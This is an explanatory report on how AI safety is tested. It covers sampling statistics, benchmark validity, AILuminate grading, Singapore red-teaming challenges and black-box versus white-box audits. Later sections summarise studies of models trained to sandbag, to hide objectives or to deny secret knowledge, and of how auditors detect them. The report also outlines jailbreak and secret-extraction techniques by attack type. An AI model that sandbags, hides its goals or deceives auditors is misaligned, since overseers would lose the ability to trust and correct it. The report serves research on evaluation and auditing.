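Answers to the same prompt also vary, so one safe answer is weak evidence that a prompt is safe. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took only its single most likely answer to each, but 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. Some of these may be mistakes by the model that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged just 0.01% of safe answers, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000.

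The shop could ask each question several times and average the results, but each extra repeat helps less. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats reduces it by more than two-thirds. After a few repeats, the shop would learn more from new questions.

Attackers are the hardest problem for these statistics because they don't pick prompts at random. If a prompt has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a leak, an attacker who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of success. Attackers can also reword the prompt. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had roughly a one-in-eight-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. They then had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings, and the worst raised the chance to 28%. An average failure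 rate over random prompts is therefore a poor guide to how long a determined attacker would need.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

Testers can sometimes extrapolate from near misses. A prompt that got a safe answer in the test may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. Testers can measure this probability by sampling many answers, or sometimes by reading off the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.

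Jones and colleagues found that the chance of a harmful answer rises in a regular pattern among the riskiest prompts. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% each have at least a 10^−4 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the top 0.1% have at least a 10^−3 chance. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 shrinks the size of the negative exponent from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If each further tenfold step shrinks it by the same factor, it falls to 2.25 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and to about 1.7 for the worst in 100,000, which is about a 2% chance of a harmful answer. The researchers fit a line through the ten highest values instead of two, plotting −log(−log p) against log n, where p is the chance of a harmful answer from the worst prompt in n.

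The method was tested mainly on Claude models from 2024, using machine-written requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer can still use such a forecast to decide whether to worry about a failure that the test never produced.

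The method has only been tried on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, a smaller jump than going from a few hundred prompts to a million queries a day. It also assumes that real prompts resemble the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer took too many samples.

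Angell and colleagues reduced that cost in 2026. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, sample answers from that version, and give each harmful answer a weight:

Weight = probability under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the real model gives it one time in 100,000, the answer counts as 0.0001 of a failure. The average over all the samples estimates the real model's failure rate on that prompt. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but it requires the model's weights, which a company that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

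The method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* needs only a model's prompts and answers. Their software generates prompts at random, keeps those that produced the most extreme behaviour, and looks for worse cases among similar prompts. It multiplies the probabilities of the successive steps, so three steps that each keep one case in ten would reach a one-in-1,000 event. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often models produce extremely long answers. However, the prompts are artificial strings of words, and they warn that the results are "not ... estimates of deployment prevalence". The shop could use such a method to compare two models, but not to predict how often its customers will see a failure.

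### What the shop can claim

If one of the 50 prompts had produced an address, the shop would know that the chatbot leaks addresses. After 50 clean answers, it can claim with 95% confidence that the chatbot leaks on at most 5.8% of prompts chosen in the same way. Readers can judge that claim only if the shop also discloses how it chose the prompts, how many distinct questions they came from and how many times it asked each one.

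The shop could not claim that the chatbot never leaks an address, however many clean answers it collected. To make that claim, it would have to change the system. If the order-lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's own records, and no other addresses are in the chatbot's documents or training data, the chatbot has no real address to leak, whatever anyone types. Engineers can check these restrictions by examining the code and the data rather than sampling the chatbot's answers.

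## Whether a test measures the risk it names

A larger sample makes a score more precise, but a precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Nobody can observe safety directly either. The shop can count the replies that a judge model marked as safe, but it needs a separate argument that a high count means the chatbot is safe.

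### A safety score that rewards refusing

Suppose a benchmark called "safety" consists of 1,000 requests for help with crimes, and the score is the share of replies that give no such help. A chatbot that refuses everything scores 100%, as in Moonshot's data disclosure test. A chatbot too incompetent to give usable instructions might score almost as well. A capable chatbot that helps with 20 of the requests scores 98% and may come last, although it is the only one of the three a customer could use.

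Including harmless requests in a test would catch a chatbot that refuses everything, but a single average over harmful and harmless requests is hard to interpret. The WildJailbreak benchmark contains both. *BenchMIRT*, a September 2026 analysis by the American research institute Ai2, found that success on its harmful prompts was associated mostly with safety, and success on its harmless ones with general reasoning. A developer could therefore raise the average by improving a model's reasoning without making the model any harder to misuse.

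*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from the social sciences. A test has convergent validity if its results are similar to those of other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if they differ from the results of tests of other properties. A safety benchmark that ranked models in nearly the same order as a mathematics exam would have poor discriminant validity, even if its prompts all looked relevant to safety.

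### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

*Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a separate work from the GovTech paper of the same title, examines how carefully researchers design benchmarks. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search and screening by GPT-4o mini left 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its designers concluded.

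Almost every paper had a weakness. About 22% didn't define the property they were testing, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested, including that of "harmlessness". Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

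Many test designers reused material written for another purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well the model will handle larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covered only conference papers, so its findings may not apply to benchmarks that companies and industry bodies publish themselves.

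### Safety scores that track general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far safety benchmarks overlap with tests of ability. They combined 12 ability benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, weighted so that the models' scores differed as much as possible. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking, on a scale from −100% (reverse order) to 100% (same order). A higher score on each safety benchmark is supposed to mean a safer model.

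| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists human-written attacks | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
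| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA looked like ability tests too. Ren and colleagues found similar overlap in around half of the safety benchmarks. They warned of "safetywashing", in which a developer could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety.

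Sometimes the overlap comes from the scoring rule. A well-calibrated model is right 60% of the time when it is 60% confident. The Brier score, a common measure, adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Lower scores are better. Of two perfectly calibrated models, one that is always 60% confident gets 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4), and one that is always 95% confident gets about 0.05. The second model's score makes it look better calibrated, but the score is lower only because the model is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

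A high correlation matters less to a company choosing a product than to someone judging safety research. The appliance shop wants correct answers about refunds and doesn't need to care whether they come from general ability. But the shop would be wrong to assume that other risks had fallen too, because the more capable models in the study were more sycophantic and knew more about weapons. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is valid either, since a test that scored models at random would also have one.

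Ai2's analysis is much larger, with 100 models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. Its software found two main dimensions, which correspond to safety and general reasoning, without any information about each benchmark's purpose. As in the 2024 study, jailbreak tests measured something separate from ability, and models with stronger reasoning did worse on WMDP.

BBQ, a test of social bias, aligned much more with reasoning than with safety. Ren and colleagues had found that scores on BBQ questions that supply enough information to answer had a 77% correlation with capability, while scores on those that don't had a correlation of −37%. What a "bias" score means therefore depends on which questions the tester includes.

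Even the safety dimension may partly reflect a tendency to refuse. Jailbreak tests generally count a refusal as a success. WildJailbreak also includes harmless prompts, where a refusal counts as a failure, and scores on those prompts grouped with the reasoning dimension instead of the safety dimension.

### AILuminate, the most developed standard test

AILuminate tests general-purpose chatbots on 12 kinds of hazardous content. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that began with tests of computing speed, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation. Version 1.0 came out on 4 December 2024, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

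*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve hazard categories. Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Five more are nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings, so testers can leave them out.

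MLCommons bought the prompts from three suppliers. It keeps 12,000 secret for official tests and offers developers another 12,000 for practice. Each set has 1,000 prompts per category. The prompts imitate people who ask for harmful content outright and people who know a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert attacker, and each exchange consists of one prompt and one reply.

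Several judge models assess whether each reply violates the rules, so the result doesn't depend on one judge that might favour its own developer's products. MLCommons keeps the exact judges secret because a developer with access to them could use them to filter a chatbot's replies and get a perfect score even if the chatbot isn't perfectly safe.

The grade depends on two numbers:

Violation rate = violating replies ÷ all replies

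Relative rate = system's violation rate ÷ reference system's violation rate

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models among those with openly available weights and under 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and uses the worse of their two rates as the reference. A system gets Very Good if its rate is at most half the reference rate, Good up to one and a half times, Fair up to three times, and Poor beyond that. If small open models improved, a chatbot could drop from Good to Fair without changing.

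A system could also be rated "Good" with more than one in five of its replies flagged as violations. The scale that accompanies MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives that rating to violation rates from 7.7% to 23.1%. Some of the flagged replies would be false alarms, because MLCommons prefers judges that flag too much to judges that miss violations.

### What "Excellent" means

Only the Excellent grade has a fixed requirement, a violation rate of no more than 0.1%. On the 12,000 official prompts, that allows at most 12 violating replies.

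The judges' false alarms make this grade particularly hard to reach. If they wrongly flagged 0.2% of acceptable replies, a perfectly safe chatbot would receive about 24 violations and miss the grade. For the other grades, false alarms also raise the reference system's violation rate, which cancels out much of the error. A chatbot that refused everything would probably do best, since a refusal is easy to judge and never counts as a violation.

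A chatbot graded Excellent could still give dangerous advice. In the specialised advice category, the judges look for a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is true. A chatbot that recommended the wrong dose of a medicine would pass if it also told the user to consult a doctor. The correct dose would fail without a disclaimer. The grade would be poor evidence that the hospital chatbot is safe, since wrong advice is its main risk. It also doesn't cover bias, long conversations or determined attackers.

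No system has received the top grade, Excellent, in MLCommons' published English results. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 named systems, all from 2024, so it doesn't help a buyer choose among current models. Four received Very Good, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight received Good, including GPT-4o, two received Fair, and one received Poor. Two Mistral models rose from Fair to Good when tested with an output filter. The largest and smallest Llama 3.1 models tested both received Good, a small sign that grades don't simply rise with ability.

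MLCommons lists the safety test as v1.0, although its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls the English and French suite v1.1. A test of resistance to jailbreaks is still a draft, v0.5. Of the 39 unnamed systems in that test, 35 received a lower grade under attack than on ordinary prompts, six of them by two grades. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that safety performance dropped for every model tested. MLCommons warns that the judges' error rates in the draft test are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

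Providers can also keep their systems out of published results. A draft Chinese test by MLCommons omits systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, which had either prohibited benchmarking or asked for their results to be left out.

### How a public test wears out

Once prompts are public, developers may train on them, sometimes unintentionally, because copies turn up in text collected from the web. Researchers call this contamination. The score can then rise without the model getting better on new prompts, as it can when the shop keeps fixing its chatbot on the same prompts.

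Tuning to the score can have a similar effect even if no prompt enters the training data. A developer who tries 20 versions of a filter and keeps the one with the best score has chosen it partly because it happens to suit those prompts. Bean and colleagues warn that a whole field can do this gradually, as developers adopt whichever techniques do well on a popular benchmark. They note that models did significantly worse on a new set of school mathematics problems than on the similar problems in GSM8K, probably because of contamination.

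AILuminate's hidden prompts make both problems easier to detect. MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool, so a system should score about the same on both. If the prompts were independent and the violation rate was around 15%, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than one percentage point. A much better score on the practice set would suggest that the developer had tuned the system to it. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set and monitor for signs of overfitting.

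Because the official prompts are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes or bias. The secrecy is also imperfect, because MLCommons tests some systems through their providers' own servers, which gives those providers the prompts and could in principle let them keep copies.

A company that runs AILuminate prompts in Moonshot gets little of this protection. Ghosh and colleagues report that a tenth of the practice set was public. That works out to 100 prompts per category, the same number as in Moonshot's data disclosure cookbook. Moonshot's default judges are single models that anyone can look up. A good result in Moonshot is not an official AILuminate grade, and the model could have trained on the prompts.

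### The same test in another language

AILuminate's first prompts were in English and followed American norms. For the French, Hindi and Chinese versions, MLCommons let its suppliers combine machine translation with human revision. Because translated prompts have limits, it also had Tattle, an Indian organisation, work with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 1,000 Hindi prompts in each of two categories.

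Singapore's red-teaming challenges show that a translated test can miss cultural stereotypes. The first challenge, in late 2024, searched for such stereotypes across nine countries. AILuminate v1.0 does not cover bias, and MLCommons' pilot work on bias includes only gender stereotypes from the English-speaking United States. Even in translation, a test limited to those stereotypes would miss, for example, one about an ethnic group in Indonesia.

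The second challenge, in January 2026, was about data leakage. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes how more than 80 red teamers from 14 countries tried to extract a secret code from each of seven simulated applications. They had three hours, half for the English versions and half for versions in a regional language. The exercise covered 12 regional languages and used two underlying models. IMDA calculated the success rate for each of four types of attack.

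| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent through wording or language | 48% | 59% |
| Altering or encoding individual characters | 22% | 53% |
| Using politeness, authority or cultural norms | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as a legitimate task | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concludes that applications in regional languages were more vulnerable to most types of attack. The evidence is strong for only one of the four types, altered characters. The gap is smaller for hidden intent and negligible for legitimate-looking tasks, and attacks based on social norms worked better in English. The participants also chose their own attacks, and what they learned in one language could help them in the other. Some applications had deliberately weak security, so these rates don't show how often commercial products leak.

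IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract a code in English, but succeeded immediately in Khmer. Some of that may have been luck, because the same Khmer question worked for one code but not for another.

The participants' observations are more useful for designing tests. The Vietnamese team solved the easy challenges within half an hour, but the same approach had much less success against applications in other languages. The Singaporean team found that colloquial Malay worked better than formal Malay translated directly from English. A tester who translated an English benchmark into formal Malay would have used the weaker attacks and might have concluded that the application was safer than it was.

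### Tests built for one use

Testers can respond to all these problems by writing a new test for each application. In the 2025 pilot that led to IMDA's first Starter Kit, one firm tested CheckMate, a Singapore service that checks suspicious messages people send in. The firm wrote 386 prompts of its own because public ones did not fit.

A standard safety benchmark could reward the wrong behaviour in a service like this. Someone who forwards a fraudulent or hateful message usually wants to know whether to believe it. Refusing to discuss the message would be acceptable under AILuminate's rules, but the user would not get the warning they needed. A useful test has to include both scams that the service should recognise and genuine messages that it should not call scams, written in the languages and style of the messages its users send.

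Private prompts are also less likely than public ones to end up in a model's training data. But the tester can't easily check a tailored test's validity with the statistics that Ren and colleagues and Ai2 used, because those require results from dozens of models. A tester with one application has to ask people who know the work whether the prompts cover the important cases, and later check whether the test predicted the failures that users report.

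The main drawback of tailored tests is that their scores are harder to compare. If one message-checking service scores 95% on its own prompts and another scores 90% on different ones, the second may still be the better service, because its test may have been harder. A company that writes its own prompts can also make them easy, deliberately or not. Both services could also run a small common benchmark and report that score separately. A buyer could compare them on the benchmark, but would still have to read the tailored prompts to interpret the other scores.

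## What black-box testing reveals and what it misses

Standard benchmarks and tailored tests both judge a system mainly by its answers. The tester sends a prompt and reads the reply, but can't see how the system produced it. This black-box access is enough to test some claims about a system, but close to useless for others.

### Levels of access

A language model turns a prompt into a reply using billions of learned numbers, called weights. It computes intermediate values, called activations, as it does so. A tester who has the weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the prompt or the weights would change the reply. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by how much of this process a tester can see, and adds a category for information about how the developer built the system.

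| Access | What the tester has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and replies | Benchmarks, red teaming, attacks borrowed from other models |
| Partial (grey-box) | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks that use the probabilities to improve a prompt step by step |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Stronger automated attacks, study of internal mechanisms, tests of what further training would bring out |
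| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, the developer's own test results | Checks on data and methods, tests aimed at known weak points |

Outside-the-box access doesn't require seeing the model's weights, and it can reveal problems that are hard to spot in a system's outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives an example from Facebook. Around 2017, the software that ranked posts in users' feeds counted an emoji reaction five times as much as a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the ranking formula early on could have asked the company to justify that choice.

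### Why toolkits mostly use black-box tests

The appliance shop rents its model from a developer, so it sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. It controls the system prompt, the filters, the policy documents and the logs, but it can't see inside the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls this grey-box access and describes it as the typical position of a business that deploys someone else's model. The shop can check whether its search step fetched the right page, but it can't check why the model misread it.

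The shop, like every other company that rents its model, couldn't use a toolkit that needed the model's weights. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition is making developers more secretive about their data and designs, which makes black-box methods more attractive to auditors. A company that runs an openly available model on its own computers could inspect its internals, but Moonshot's connectors would still pass only prompts and replies.

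### The case against relying on answers alone

Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that querying a system is useful but not always enough, and they differ mainly in emphasis. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access, because only access to the finished model gives direct evidence of how it behaves. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so an auditor can't determine these from the data or design documents alone.

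Casper and colleagues' first criticism is that the prompts testers think of tend to miss unusual failures such as backdoors, which are behaviours that a hidden trigger switches on. They add that no finite number of queries gives a guarantee without further assumptions. If a backdoor leaves no trace in the model's other answers, a tester working from outside can only guess the trigger, and so in general cannot find the backdoor efficiently.

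Cen and Alur's argument applies better to ordinary failures. A black-box tester can try situations that have not yet come up in use, and can choose each new prompt based on earlier answers, which makes a test of a given size more likely to detect a problem. They also accept that testing requires assumptions. An auditor who states where the inputs come from can calculate how often the test will give a wrong verdict. The coverage problem is therefore serious mainly for claims that no failure exists.

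Black-box attacks may also be weaker than attacks that use the model's gradients. Suppose a tester wants to find a prompt that makes the chatbot insult a customer. Without access to the model's internals, the tester can try different wordings and keep the promising ones. With gradients, software can calculate which changes to the prompt are likely to make the insult more probable, and it often finds strings of gibberish that no person would think of.

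The gap between black-box and white-box attacks is smaller for language models than for image classifiers, where gradient methods dominate. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that people write some of the most effective attacks on language models by hand. Testers can also develop an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one, which is how researchers produced some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

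A failure found from outside also has an advantage as evidence because nobody can dispute that the system produced it. White-box testers sometimes alter the model's activations directly instead of writing a prompt. It is reassuring if the model still behaves well, but if it misbehaves, there may be no prompt that would have the same effect, and the shop's customers can only type prompts.

The causes of a model's behavior are harder to find with black-box testing. Casper and colleagues consider a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but finding no difference is weak evidence about questions the tester didn't try. A white-box tester can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If good probes fail, the model probably doesn't represent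 the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them. Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute, because the reasons models give often don't match how they reached their answers.

Cen and Alur defend black-box audits by pointing out that many rules are about outcomes rather than causes. New York City, for example, requires employers who use hiring software to have it checked for differences in selection rates between groups, and an auditor can estimate those rates from the outputs. Ignoring the mechanism also lets auditors use one standard test on many systems. But Cen and Alur concede that a black-box audit can't show what the developers intended, whether they followed good practice, or why the system treated a particular person badly. A developer trying to repair a fault or a court trying to assign blame would need more information.

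The argument about modification is the hardest for a black-box tester to answer. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains, and further training on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo the safeguards. A tester who can train the model can find out what would resurface. Cen and Alur point out that a black-box test examines the specific model the company will release and still works after the company changes the model. That is enough for the shop, which can retest its chatbot after each change, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know what a thief could do with stolen weights.

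Filters cause a similar problem for anyone measuring a model's capabilities. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that a product's guardrails can hide the model's abilities, and that limits on the number of queries can leave testers with too little data. Reading the model's written reasoning can help testers tell a refusal from an inability. The shop, however, needs to test with the filters on, because that is the version its customers will use.

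### Experiments that varied the testers' access

Researchers can measure what access is worth by planting a secret in a model and asking testers to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way training rewards answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, recount. Access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team limited to an ordinary interface failed, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

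The result supports Casper and colleagues, but only weakly. The test involved one model and only one team with restricted access. Those who succeeded had the training data as well as the weights, so the comparison can't show how much looking inside the model contributed.

Later experiments have produced more favorable results for black-box methods. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One model gave advice that fitted the user's gender but denied knowing it. Another followed coded instructions, and a third gave hints about a secret word. A smaller model then had to guess each secret using various tools.

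The best tool was prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Prefilling and a related technique succeeded more than 90% of the time for gender and coded instructions, but worked less well for the secret word. White-box tools also helped, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without its activations representing the secret at that moment, which leaves the tools nothing to find.

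AuditBench is a larger comparison, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, made-up citations or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective additional tool, in which a second model writes many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, raised the success rate to 58%. Similar tools reached 52% with prefilling and 53% by writing the user's side of the conversation.

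White-box tools did worse overall, but they helped with some models. In one version of the model, the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found it in one of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in eight of 16 with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable themes. With either of two black-box tools, however, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

How Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models mattered even more. They taught some models the behaviour through example conversations, then penalised confessions in further training. Across all the tools, the agent identified the behaviour in only 22% of runs on these models, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A tester who doesn't know how a model learned its hidden behaviour therefore can't know which of these success rates applies.

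The black-box tools in these experiments are also more powerful than those many toolkit users have. Cywiński and colleagues count any text-only technique as black-box, including having the model continue a half-written user message, which they describe as non-standard access. If the shop's supplier accepts only ordinary chat messages, the 35.5% figure fits the shop's situation better than the 58% figure.

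### When the model's own account is misleading

Black-box methods may do well in such experiments partly because the models' explanations reveal how they make decisions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this by controlling how honestly models explained their decisions. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule that used up to four of ten listed facts. Some models were trained to give the true rule as their reason, some to give a false one, and some were not trained to give reasons. A testing program was given ten decisions by each model and had to predict others. The table shows how often it was right.

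| What the model learned to say | Ten decisions only | With the model's explanation | With the best white-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| No reasons | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| A false rule | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

Asking the model was the best method when its answers were truthful, but misleading answers made the results worse than not asking at all. The best white-box tool, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact affected the decision, helped in all three cases, but only by about four to six points. Most of the other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit.

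The UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Claude's developer, Anthropic, ran a game to test what happens when someone tries to fool the testers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe how one team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a trigger. One trigger was two-space indentation, instead of the usual four, in the description of the model's tools. The other three were harmless, but two had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, and the third was a small model padded to look large.

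A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It had the weights and could use probes, but it relied mainly on prompting and reading transcripts. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three harmless models of sandbagging and declared Cedar, one of the sandbaggers, the only model fit for deployment. Cedar had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The probes would have led to somewhat better predictions, but the team didn't trust them enough.

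The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, and its performance jumped, which revealed that it was sandbagging. But they still judged only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time. Later analysis found that this kind of training restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the harmless models as well, so a jump in performance is not proof of sandbagging.

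The game was deliberately hard, and a single team judging five models can't establish a detection rate. In an easier trial round, black-box methods mostly worked. The results are most relevant to a developer who might train a model to deceive its examiners, and less relevant to a shop checking whether its chatbot gets refund periods wrong.

### How much access each question needs

Goyal and colleagues simultaneously varied the tester's access, the number of queries and the size of the program analysing the results. The value of access depended heavily on the question.

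Looking inside a model hardly improved estimates of the gap between its average predictions for two groups. It reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03, whereas more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the analysing program was large enough. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Asenion's bias test of interview-scoring software estimated this kind of gap.

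Goyal and colleagues simulated a cheating developer that, when asked for the model's response to one input, returned its response to another. The substituted answers were plausible, and a tester who saw only a yes or no scored 0.50 however many queries it made, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to all the internal layers raised the average score to about 0.69.

This qualifies a claim that Cen, a co-author of both papers, made with Alur in 2024. They wrote that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. The guarantee holds only if the answers come from the system the company will deploy and that system behaves the same when it can tell it is being tested.

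Access to internal activity from a single layer helped detect lies told by four large language models. A detector trained on 3,000 transcripts without internal activity scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 scored by one trained on 100 transcripts with activity from a single layer. A detector trained on 3,000 transcripts with that activity scored 0.98. Adding more layers barely improved the average score, although one of the four models, from Mistral, was an exception. A developer unwilling to give testers full access might agree to share activity from one layer.

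### The limits of looking inside

The lie detectors also show that activations aren't a reliable guide to whether a model is lying. Goyal and colleagues trained the detectors on cases where the model had been instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on average on lies of that kind but only 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user who stated a harmful purpose. For some kinds of lie, more access made the results worse, perhaps because the detector had learned details specific to its training examples.

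White-box tools can also mislead an investigator. One tool in AuditBench adjusts a model's activations to make it more honest. The adjusted models often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the investigating agent followed these false leads. Its success rate fell to 22.3%, compared with 35.5% when it investigated by chatting with the models.

Some of the successes may also overstate what white-box tools can do. Researchers usually plant a secret with a short period of extra training, which can leave unusually clear traces in the model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues found this in an earlier version of their experiment. When they mixed unrelated conversations into the training data, their white-box tools became much less effective at finding the secret word. Behaviour that emerges gradually over long training may be even harder to find.

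A tester with white-box access can still send prompts, so they lose nothing by having it. The evidence supports adding it when someone may be hiding something or when the tester needs to train the model, but doesn't show that current tools can certify a model as safe by inspecting it.

### Supervised access

Giving testers more than black-box access is riskier for the developer. Weights are valuable, and anyone who stole them could run the model or remove its safeguards. Training data may contain personal information, and training methods are trade secrets. Black-box access carries some of these risks too. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract text from its training data or train an imitation.

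Casper and colleagues propose several ways to let testers see more without handing over the model:

- The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets testers run white-box analyses remotely.
- Testers develop their analysis on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs it on the real ones.
- Testers work at the developer's premises in a secure room, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.
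- Contracts and laws bind testers to confidentiality and bar conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

Remote analysis is hard to secure because certain results calculated from a model's weights could let someone reconstruct them. Sharing a small subset of the weights, however, may be harmless. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for developers to object to particular requests and for someone to rule on those objections.

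They also argue that auditors may be less of a leak risk than employees, whom rival companies regularly try to recruit. That is plausible for a single auditor, but a firm that examines several developers would hold secrets from all of them. On-site work also makes testers more dependent on the developer's cooperation. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a larger number of outside auditors with more independence but less access.

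These results suggest that if a developer refuses to reveal a model's internals, an auditor checking for bias could negotiate for more queries instead and lose very little. An auditor who suspects that the developer is substituting answers should not accept that trade.

The shop can't offer any of these arrangements, because the model isn't its own. White-box evidence would have to come from the model's developer or from an auditor the developer had given access. The shop could then add black-box tests of its application, which the developer has never seen.

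### What black-box evidence can settle

Black-box evidence is sufficient for claims about what a system does on specified inputs. Testers can use it to prove that the chatbot leaks an address, estimate how often it misstates the refund period, or show whether interview software scores men and women differently. In each case they want to know about the outputs themselves, so observing them is enough, provided they come from the system that people will use.

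When the evidence is inconclusive, somebody still has to decide what follows. Cen and Alur compare this to the burden of proof in law. An auditor can presume that a system complies with a rule, or that it doesn't, until the evidence shows otherwise. Presuming compliance gives companies a reason to supply as little evidence as possible, while presuming non-compliance gives them a reason to supply more.

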